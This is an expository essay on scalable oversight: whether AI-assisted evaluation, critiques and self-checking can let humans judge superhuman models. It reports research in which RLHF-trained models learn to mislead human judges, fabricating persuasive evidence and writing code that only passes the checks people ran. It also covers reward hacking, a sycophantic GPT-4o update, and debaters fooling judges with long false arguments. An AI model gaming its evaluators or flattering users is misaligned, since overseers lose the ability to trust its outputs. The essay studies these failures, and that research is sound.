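# Whether AI-assisted evaluation can keep pace with superhuman policies

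## The problem of judging work beyond one's own ability

In AI-assisted evaluation, a person judges the work of one AI system with the help of another. For example, the person reads a program that the first system wrote, the second system points out possible errors, and the person then decides. Such help matters because developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding tools, rely on people to rate a model's outputs during training and to decide afterwards whether it is fit for release. Both jobs require telling good work from bad, and it is doubtful that people can do this once the model is better at the task than they are. Researchers call this difficulty scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task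 requires.

The policy is the AI system whose outputs people judge. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the system has done and observed so far to the probabilities of its next action. For a language model, this is a mapping from the text so far to the probabilities of the next fragment of text. A policy is superhuman at a task when its work is better than that of any human available to judge it, even if people surpass it at other tasks. The same policy can therefore be superhuman at cryptography for a firm that employs no cryptographer but not for one that does.

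### How a verdict becomes behaviour

Developers usually use human judgments to train a policy through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides this into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, for example by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and use these to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a number, how well people would rate the answer. Finally, they let the policy write many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. They use a reward model because, as Leike and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that rating every one by hand is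 usually impractical.

Raters' errors pass easily to the reward model and then to the policy. Suppose that the people who rate research reports favour those that cite statistics but seldom check them. The reward model learns only from the ratings, so it gives higher scores to reports with statistics, whether real or invented. Training pushes the policy toward higher scores, so the policy comes to supply statistics, including invented ones. This can happen without anyone intending it. Random slips by individual raters do much less harm than mistakes most raters share, because random slips tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when people judge work beyond their ability, because they often rely on the same few cues.

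Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training score that imitates such judgments. Training raises the score, and if the score shares weaknesses with human judgment, it also raises human approval, even if correctness doesn't change. The researchers trained small models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then paid people to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs that people approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The equivalent share for reading questions,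 using a reward model made for that task, rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. After training, the model wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought to run, and it fabricated more persuasive evidence.

There were too few human ratings of the programs, so the training score instead measured whether the code passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models' outputs improved and misled people far less often. This points to the flawed score, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the cause.

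An AI judge is open to the same treatment. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, after suppressing its step-by-step reasoning so that it often went wrong. The share of answers that the judge accepted climbed from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are correct, *f* the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The judge then accepts *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all outputs, which differs from the true share *a* by

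(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

Training against the judge raises *f*. Since *f* cannot exceed 1, the difference *f* − *a* cannot exceed 1 − *a*, the policy's error rate. This kind of inflation is therefore small when the policy is nearly always right. But a superhuman policy may beat every available human on a set of problems and still fail most of them.

Even when human raters judge correctly, the reward model only approximates their judgments. Lambert writes that when training runs too long, the score typically keeps rising while the quality of the outputs peaks and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures this effect by replacing the human raters with a fixed "gold" model, so that researchers can compare the gold model's scores with those of the reward model trained to imitate it. Scoring well on the training signal without doing what it was meant to reward is called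 reward hacking.

Relying on user approval has let a flawed model reach the public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this behaviour to a combination of changes, including an added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI relied on user approval again when it decided to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to small-scale trials suggesting that users liked it.

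Raters can also be too harsh. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that people may rate a correct answer very poorly if they cannot fully understand it, and so discourage work that is better than their own.

### Help from an assistant

A judge is whoever gives the final verdict, whether a human or a model weaker than the policy. An assistant is an AI system that helps the judge, usually by writing critiques. A critique states a flaw in the output specifically enough for someone else to check it, so "this code looks unsafe" does not qualify.

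*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives a small example. A user asks for a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". The policy's code tests whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir", which looks reasonable. The assistant's critique identifies the test as insecure, because someone could give another directory a similar name, and recommends a more robust comparison. A reviewer who would not have noticed the flaw can confirm it in a minute, because a path that begins with "/safedir-private" also starts with "/safedir".

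A policy might write that function overnight as part of a program containing several hundred others, and the reviewer could not read all of it with care. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues employed had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, and they took a median of about fifty minutes to review a single answer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. At OpenAI, where they work, an AI reviewer examines every proposed change to the code. A critique lets the judge check one claim about one line instead of searching the whole program for anything that might be wrong.

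In an early OpenAI experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Some labelers worked alone and others saw up to eight critiques. To check that critiques helped labelers find real flaws and not just make more complaints, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and record what the flaw was. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without (each ±5 points). The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the complaints valid with critiques and 73% without, so assistance did not noticeably increase the share of spurious complaints.

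Assistance helped, but labelers who had it still missed more than half of the planted flaws. A larger limitation is that people could already judge these summaries. The work took them up to about ten minutes, and a human had devised every planted flaw. Saunders and colleagues concede that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones, and they had not yet trained a policy on the assisted verdicts. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques in their tests, but a reader may not understand a correct critique. The experiment shows that critiques can direct a competent judge's attention to a flaw, but not whether they help a judge who looks at the right line and still cannot tell if the critique is true.

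### What keeping pace requires

The capability gap is how much more able the policy is than the unaided judge on the task. In 2022 researchers had to simulate this gap because, as Anthropic noted then, no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Two years later McAleese and colleagues predicted that models would soon produce work that even seasoned experts could not reliably assess. AI systems are now ahead of the experts in parts of programming and mathematics. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time limits as the contestants. The best human score was 498.27, a figure also given in Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). In mathematics, Anthropic has published the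 first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote over 11 days, largely on its own.

Both of those achievements could be checked automatically, but a great deal of work cannot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so approval does not indicate correctness. Unaided people can still correct AI systems, but not often. Across a varied set of realistic tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) finds people right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses tasks on which models do badly, and even there the figure is 12.7%.

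Assisted evaluation keeps pace if it meets three separate requirements:

- **Accuracy across the gap:** assisted verdicts stay accurate as the capability gap grows.
- **Accuracy under training:** they stay accurate when developers train the policy on them.
- **Bearable cost:** the human time and computing that each verdict takes remain affordable.

In a talk on code review, Trębacz says the aim is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

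Accuracy here means agreement with ground truth, the correct verdict as known independently of the judge. Average accuracy can hide how well judges catch a model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested assistance in which a model splits a task into parts and fills in the answers it is confident of. The accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole difference, but the pattern is a concern because the committees improved mostly on questions where the model needed no correction. A widening gap in ability between judge and system is a further problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games in which every method succeeded less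 often as the overseen system grew stronger.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs may not hold once a policy is trained to produce answers the judge accepts. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted correct answers about 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones. After training, the margin was 6 points. Testing the judge on the original answers could not have revealed this drop, because the policy had not yet been trained against the judge when it produced them.

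Cost has two sides. Leike and colleagues ask that aligned systems be no more expensive to train than others, since a large difference would tempt developers to do without the safeguards. For a single critique, Trębacz and colleagues write the balance as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

An assistant that reports every conceivable flaw can make this quantity negative, even if it misses nothing.

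An evaluation method can meet one requirement and fail another. Experts with unlimited time may give excellent verdicts, but Wen and colleagues observe that such verdicts cost too much for large-scale training. An AI judge is cheap, but the one Zhou used lost most of its value as soon as a policy was trained against it.

Whether any form of assistance can meet all three requirements against a superhuman policy is disputed, and the answer depends on four considerations. First, an assistant built from the same model as the policy may share all of the policy's ability, or it may fail to put into words a flaw that the model can in some sense detect. Second, a critique improves the verdict only if the judge can verify the flaw once the assistant has pointed it out. Third, some faults, such as an omission, a mediocre whole made of acceptable parts, or a harm that arrives years later, are not contained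 in any single line or sentence. Fourth, some outputs may need no judgement, because a proof checker, a test or an experiment can settle whether they are right, if someone has correctly stated what "right" means.

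## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

All four considerations depend on the assumption that judging an output takes less ability than producing it. If judging took as much ability, a person who needed a policy to do a task could never tell whether it had done the task well. Leike and colleagues stated the assumption in 2018, writing that for many of the tasks people want solved, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". In their usage, "easier" can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They also allow the sense used in complexity theory, which ranks problems by the resources needed to solve them.

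The assumption that checking work is easier than doing it makes it worthwhile to train a policy on ratings. People who train a policy by demonstrating a task must know roughly how to do it, and the policy seldom becomes much better than they are. Rating results avoids that limit. In Go, for example, it may be very hard to say which moves won a game, but it is easy to say who won, and the learning algorithm can use that result to learn which moves help. If the assumption holds, people can train policies to do things they cannot do themselves.

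Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because deciding whether "yes" is correct is the same task as answering the question. They propose requiring an explanation along with the answer, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to come up with. This works less well if training rewards explanations for being persuasive, as it did for the models Wen and colleagues trained.

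The assumption also concerns *outcomes*, meaning what happens after the policy acts. But a judge often has to decide before anyone has used the program or carried out the economic plan. Predicting from the plan alone what would happen if a government followed it can be as hard as writing it.

### Three claims behind one slogan

People usually shorten the assumption to "evaluation is easier than generation", or "verification is easier than generation". The short form covers at least three claims, which can be true or false separately:

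- The same-agent claim: a person or system needs less effort to check a piece of work than to produce work of that quality.
- The weaker-judge claim: a judge can tell good work from bad even when the judge could not have produced the good work at all.
- The critique claim: a judge can confirm or reject a stated flaw more easily than the judge can assess the whole output.

The same-agent claim supports the weaker-judge claim only up to a point. Suppose that one could rank all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, which is a considerable simplification. Let *g*(*a*) be the hardest task that an agent of ability *a* can do, and *c*(*a*) the hardest task whose results it can check. The same-agent claim is then *c*(*a*) > *g*(*a*). For a judge of ability *h* to check everything that a policy of ability *p* can do, however, the condition is

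*c*(*h*) ≥ *g*(*p*).

If people can check work up to twice as difficult as any they can do, they can check all of the policy's work until it can do tasks more than twice as difficult as theirs. Beyond that, some of its work is too difficult for them to check, even though checking is still easier than doing for both people and the policy. Because the policy's ability keeps rising, a fixed advantage in checking is eventually not enough.

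Critiques might escape this limit, because a flaw doesn't necessarily become harder to confirm as the work around it becomes harder to produce. Checking whether "/safedir-private" begins with "/safedir" takes the same comparison whether the program has ten lines or a million. Saunders and colleagues say a key assumption of their approach is that evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original task, and they give the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. For part of their study, they built artificial tasks, partly because critiques of these tasks are easier to evaluate than the answers. In one task, adding two six-digit numbers, a critique names one wrong digit and gives the right one. Results on such tasks can show how well models write critiques, but they aren't evidence that critiques are easy to check in general.

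### Numbers, chess moves and proofs

Factoring is the most favorable case for checking. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, explains that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed answer takes a split second. All three claims hold here, and the weaker-judge claim holds especially strongly, because anyone whose computer can multiply can check an answer, however intelligent its source.

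With a small change to the question, checking becomes harder than doing the work. It is easy to make a number that is the product of exactly two primes by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but deciding whether someone else's large number is such a product seems to require factoring it. A reader raised this example in response to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022). If the maker of the number also supplies the two primes, checking is trivial again. How easy an answer is to check therefore depends a good deal on what comes with it, which is why Leike and colleagues ask for explanations.

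In chess, a single move is harder to judge than a whole game. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won, but a judge has to see about as far ahead as the player to say whether a move was the best available, so even the same-agent claim looks doubtful here. Critiques help with some bad moves. A beginner can check the critique "This loses the queen in two moves" by playing it out on the board, but an average player can't confirm that a move leads to a slightly worse ending thirty moves later. Good moves can also look bad. Leike and colleagues recall that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, turned one game with its 37th move, which no human would have recommended.

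Geoffrey Irving disputes the idea that games, because their rules settle who won, show how a weak judge can train a strong player. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that studies how to align superintelligent systems, and was formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a Go program trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon becomes a bad Go player. It learns moves that work only against that opponent, and loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a good amateur, has noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weak opponents. The program's games were all scored correctly, but a win against a weak opponent is poor evidence of good play, just as approval from a weak judge is poor evidence of good work.

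Proofs are easier to judge than chess moves because a reader can check them one step at a time. An idea that took years to find may take an afternoon to follow, so for a mathematician in the same field the same-agent claim holds by a wide margin. A less able reader can also check a proof if the author fills in more of the steps, though this makes it longer, and with enough detail a computer can check every step. Critiques of proofs are often easy to confirm, since one counterexample is enough to refute a step. But a reader who has confirmed three errors and seen the author fix them has still not checked the rest of the proof.

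### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

The argument over large programs mainly concerns the gap between confirming an error and establishing that there are none. Wentworth first addresses a mathematical defence of the slogan. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. Wentworth objects that this shows only that checking is easier than solving *among problems for which checking is easy*. As an example outside NP, he notes that writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program halts.

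Several readers thought the comparison was unfair because it set writing one program against judging all possible programs. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, made a practical version of this objection in his replies to the essay. If he asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he would tell the author to try again rather than try to settle whether it halts. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is taller by a ten-millionth of an inch can ask for a taller pile. A judge who can reject unclear work never has to decide the hard cases, and a policy can easily produce new attempts.

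This answer is good as long as difficult outputs *look* difficult. Wentworth replied that they may not when an adversary chooses them, because the adversary can look for cases that the judge will wrongly find clear. Training on a flawed score can have the same effect without any malice, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

The problem is worst in security. Wentworth maintains that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure, because a programmer can keep to techniques he or she understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, since an attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness in one place while the defender must watch everything. But he argued that AI-assisted oversight requires people only to verify a correct claim that a particular weakness exists, which is quite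 easy in practice, rather than to do the defender's job alone. He had looked at entries to a contest for "underhanded" programs, written to seem innocent while doing something harmful, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

So Christiano defended the critique claim, not the weaker-judge claim for people working without help. The distinction he relied on has some theoretical support. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato separate discovering true statements about a program from checking statements that are supplied, and they formalize the common belief that discovery is harder. They also prove, for both tasks, a version of Rice's theorem, the classic result that no algorithm can settle every case of any non-trivial question about what programs do. Checking a supplied statement may be easier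 than discovering a true one and still have no method that always succeeds.

Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that was hard to verify even after someone had described it. Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice such examples if they existed, so the lack of them proves little. He suggested that juries offer indirect evidence, since they are notoriously unreliable, perhaps because ordinary people often cannot follow when one lawyer correctly points out another's mistake. Another reader replied that courts may explain the criteria badly, or jurors may ignore them. Christiano gave a stronger reply, which was that someone who claims to have found a software vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system, whether or not anyone else follows the reasoning. His argument seems right for software, but it is less reassuring about work whose failures nobody can demonstrate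 on demand.

It also leaves open what a judge should conclude when the assistant finds nothing. One reader described the loop that critiques make possible, in which an AI system names a problem, people fix it, and the system looks again. The loop removes flaws, but what people want in the end is a reason to believe that none is left. Some arithmetic shows how weak a reason the assistant's silence can be. Let *q* be the share of outputs with a serious flaw and *d* the share of those flaws that the assisted judge finds, and suppose that the judge never rejects a sound output. Among the outputs the judge approves, the share with a serious flaw is

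*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

Saunders and colleagues found that labelers caught 45% of planted flaws with assistance and 27% without it. If half of all outputs are flawed, then 35% of approved outputs would be flawed at the assisted rate and 42% at the unaided rate. Each critique in that experiment may have been easy to confirm, but approval would still have been rather weak evidence that an output was sound.

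### Economic policies and research plans

For some work, even a single critique is hard to confirm. A speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an AI system that writes a big report on public policy. People who do not understand the science or the implications cannot give it good feedback, so they need help from AI. That help may not be enough. Saunders and colleagues give a counterexample to their own key assumption, noting that judging a plan to deal with climate change raises economic questions no easier than the original one. Suppose the plan includes a carbon tax, and the assistant objects that the tax would drive factories abroad without reducing emissions. The objection is specific and would be decisive if true. But to check it, the judge has to estimate how firms would respond to the tax, which is a large part of what writing a good plan required.

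The same-agent claim is also doubtful here. The hard part of writing an economic plan is coming up with one that would work, and an author can hardly know that a plan would work without checking it. Producing a good plan and checking it are therefore largely the same work.

Wentworth (2024) thinks that much of ordinary life resembles this case more than it resembles factoring. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that his main disagreement with Christiano is over how easy it generally is to verify solutions. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. His other examples identify several obstacles, only some of which a cleverer assistant removes. A shopper who wants the best refrigerator by his own long-term values could not use even a purported proof that one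 model is best, because he does not know those values well enough to check the proof's assumptions. A reader of a biology paper can look for signs of manipulated statistics, but cannot establish from the paper alone that its result is correct. A worker who made one part of a product built by a hundred people may see the product fail and still not know whether that part was to blame. This last case is a problem for the 2018 assumption, because the work remains hard to judge even though the outcome is known.

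Wentworth's readers fairly replied that shoppers only need a refrigerator that improves their lives, not the best one, and can often choose it with a small fraction of the research needed to find all its defects. People gain enormously by relying on work they could not do and have barely checked. Wentworth's examples of household goods are better evidence that buyers tolerate mediocre products than that they accept disastrous ones. He also attributes to Christiano a broader view than Christiano had expressed in a comment on the earlier essay, where Christiano granted that in plenty of cases verification is no easier than generation.

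The most consequential case is research, because some developers hope to hand alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, to AI systems themselves. Jan Leike, first author of the 2018 paper, has been the most prominent defender of this plan. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he gives five reasons for optimism. One is that evaluation is easier than generation, which he calls a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. Another is that the goal is modest, since people need to align only a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, and need not solve every problem in advance. He repeated the claim about research to 80,000 Hours in 2023. But his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* uses the example of a model that writes an entire code base while a second model points out possible bugs. This example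 supports the critique claim for code, where a bug can be reproduced, but applying it to research requires further argument.

Christiano's everyday evidence from research is that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Wentworth replied that this is only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He is right about most delegation, where a mistake wastes money or time and the client learns from it. Reviewing a plan for aligning a very capable system is closer to Wentworth's case, since a single missed flaw could be disastrous.

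A research plan also raises some questions that are much harder to settle than others. If an assistant notices that a proposed experiment has no control group, any competent scientist can quickly confirm it. But scientists may disagree for years about whether the whole programme addresses the wrong problem. Benchmarks that compare a judge's verdicts on research proposals with those of experts can measure only how far the judge agrees with the experts.

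### Plans that no person could check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that optimism about AI survives because people describe its work too abstractly. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), he describes an optimist who pictures a helpful AI supplying complete recipes for advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem when asked how safe it would be. Yudkowsky prefers to imagine one definite output, such as megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place. Such instructions would be powerful, and no human could check what they were all for. He thinks it helps little if the system only writes the plan and people carry it out, because the danger is in the plan.

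The slogan about evaluation is loose in the same way. People can easily think of factoring when they ask whether humans can check a superhuman policy, but of an economic programme when they ask what the policy would be good for.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in the same exchange that plans with very large effects are frightening, but thought that safeguards could still gain time. If people must carry out a plan themselves, a catastrophic plan has to be complicated enough that they do not recognize the danger, and devising such a plan takes a more intelligent system than causing a catastrophe alone would. Shah thought such measures were reasonably likely to work until AI systems were capable enough to help end the danger. In terms of the inequality above, both men expect *g*(*p*) to overtake *c*(*h*) eventually, but they disagree about how much useful work a policy can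 do before then.

Yudkowsky's example suggests that people can't reliably evaluate the instructions by reading them unaided. To show that critiques wouldn't help, it needs the further premise that a critic could not turn a fault in the instructions into something a person can confirm. Irving has described evidence that the critic may not even find the fault. In experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, pairs of people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. One successful strategy was to present a long, complicated argument for a false answer, in which neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only protest that something must be wrong. The judge in such a debate has no critique to check, so it doesn't help if critiques are easy to check.

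Irving and Yudkowsky publicly debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky opened by saying that "superalignment", the alignment of superhuman systems, is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving raised his hand high, the agreed signal for strong disagreement. He had previously told 80,000 Hours that no current method definitely works at scale, but he hopes that mathematical theory and small, carefully designed experiments will show which methods break down above human level and which do not. On this point, he and Yudkowsky disagree far more about the prospects of research than about the merits of present-day oversight.

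Christiano's position has become similarly guarded, or at least he now states its limits more plainly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November 2026. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better graders and repairs to reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2022, because critiques that people can confirm may greatly extend the range of reliable judgement without extending it indefinitely. But the hope relies heavily on one of the hardest cases, because somebody will have to judge a research plan if AI systems propose the solution.

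### What assisted evaluation has to assume

The case for assistants is meant to derive the weaker-judge claim from the other two. The same-agent claim must hold for the assistant, so an assistant as capable as the policy must be able to find the serious flaws in the policy's work, including those that training has made hard to see. The critique claim must hold for the judge, who must be able to confirm those flaws once the assistant has stated them. If both claims hold, a person can reach the right verdict on work they could never have produced. The first condition failed in the physics debates, where equally able critics could not find the flaw, and the second failed with the climate plan, where the judge could not confirm the flaw.

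## The argument that an assistant made from the policy is as capable as the policy

Human judges do not improve as fast as policies do, but an assistant might, because developers can make it from the policy itself. For example, they can give a finished program back to the network that wrote it and ask it to find bugs. The network can use everything it has learned about programming for both jobs, so a better policy also makes a better assistant. OpenAI reviews its own code this way. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer and the generator are part of the same Codex model.

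This argument goes further than recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. In their proposal, the agent from one round of training helps people judge the agent from the next, so the assistant is always a round behind. Saunders and colleagues removed the lag by training a single model both to write summaries and to critique them, which they say leaves "no capability asymmetry" between the two roles. They expected that any mistake the model "knows about" as a writer it would also know about as a critic. Knowing about a flaw here only means containing information about it that could affect what the model does.

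The argument needs four premises:

- Shared knowledge: an assistant with the policy's own weights, the learned numbers that fix how a network behaves, knows whatever the policy knows.
- Noticing: it takes no more ability to notice a flaw than to avoid it.
- Expression: training can make the assistant state the flaws it notices.
- Candour: nothing in training rewards the assistant for leaving a flaw out.

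If all four are true, the assistant can report any flaw that the policy could have avoided, and it improves as fast as the policy does.

Even then, the assistant will miss some flaws. Suppose a proof contains a false step. If the policy made a careless mistake, the same network could well catch it on a second look. If the policy learned that false steps of this kind get past the judge, the network may contain the information needed to expose the step. But if the policy relied on a false lemma that everything in its training suggests is true, its copy has the same training and no better reason to object. The argument therefore applies mainly to carelessness and deception, and Saunders and colleagues chiefly hoped that an equally smart critic would expose answers that merely look good. A judge who wants to know whether the proof is correct also has to consider errors caused by the policy's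 ignorance.

An assistant with the same weights as the policy may also have less information. A policy may read a hundred files while writing a change to a program, and an assistant that sees only the changed lines cannot use the contents of those files. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer did significantly better with access to the whole repository.

### Self-critique in larger models

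The first substantial test of the argument came in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues had five models of increasing capability critique their own summaries. The share of summaries in which labelers found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Even when labelers had found a flaw in a summary, a given critic was less likely to write a helpful critique of it if the summary came from a larger model. But larger models were also better critics, and this effect was stronger, so the share of a model's own flawed summaries for which it could write a helpful critique rose with scale.

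This result was encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. When labelers find no flaw in a summary, it may be good or its flaw may be well hidden, and the same labelers, working alone, missed most of the flaws that people had deliberately planted. The models had also learned to critique by imitating critiques that labelers wrote, so they were unlikely to produce one that no labeler would have thought of. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning trained both the writer and the critic.

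Later models, which do have such training, gain surprisingly little from checking themselves. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. One model solved a problem and another, or the same one, reasoned about the answer and declared it correct or incorrect. To measure the benefit, they imagined asking the solver again and again until the verifier accepts an answer. With *a* again the share of correct answers, and *f* and *m* the verifier's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, the improvement, which they call verifier gain, is

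*a*(1 − *m*) / [*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*] − *a*.

For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier rejects 10% of its correct answers and accepts 30% of its wrong ones, then 82% of the accepted answers are right. If the verifier accepts 70% of the wrong answers, only 66% of the accepted answers are right.

Self-verification gave the smallest gains, and more accurate solvers gained no more from it than weak ones. In the two model families that could be compared before and after training for step-by-step reasoning, the training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because strong models already check themselves while they work. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

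If they are right, the noticing premise can be true of a policy's first draft but of little use for the version it submits. By then the policy has removed the errors its own checking could find. Most of the remaining errors are ones that this kind of checking misses, so a copy of the policy will tend to miss them too. Better checking improves the policy's outputs, but it can leave the assistant with less to contribute, even though the two remain equally capable.

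### Blind spots in common

Some failures of self-checking are easy to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error in text from someone else. The rate of this "blind spot" was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct it. Giving an assistant the policy's output as a document to review can avoid much of this problem.

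Running the checker in a fresh session does not remove every weakness it shares with the writer, though. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes proofs for open research problems in mathematics. At first they used the same model to write and check proofs in separate sessions, so the checker never saw the writer's reasoning. The checker still often missed subtle flaws, which they attribute to reasoning tendencies the two sessions shared.

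Even models from different companies resemble each other in this way. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. The correction for chance matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure is

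(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, and expected agreement is what unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. They then had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. All nine were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this remained true after an adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

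The most worrying result for the capability-matching argument is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this when they sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency. It also reports that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

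Newer results also show different models making similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred on questions about Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

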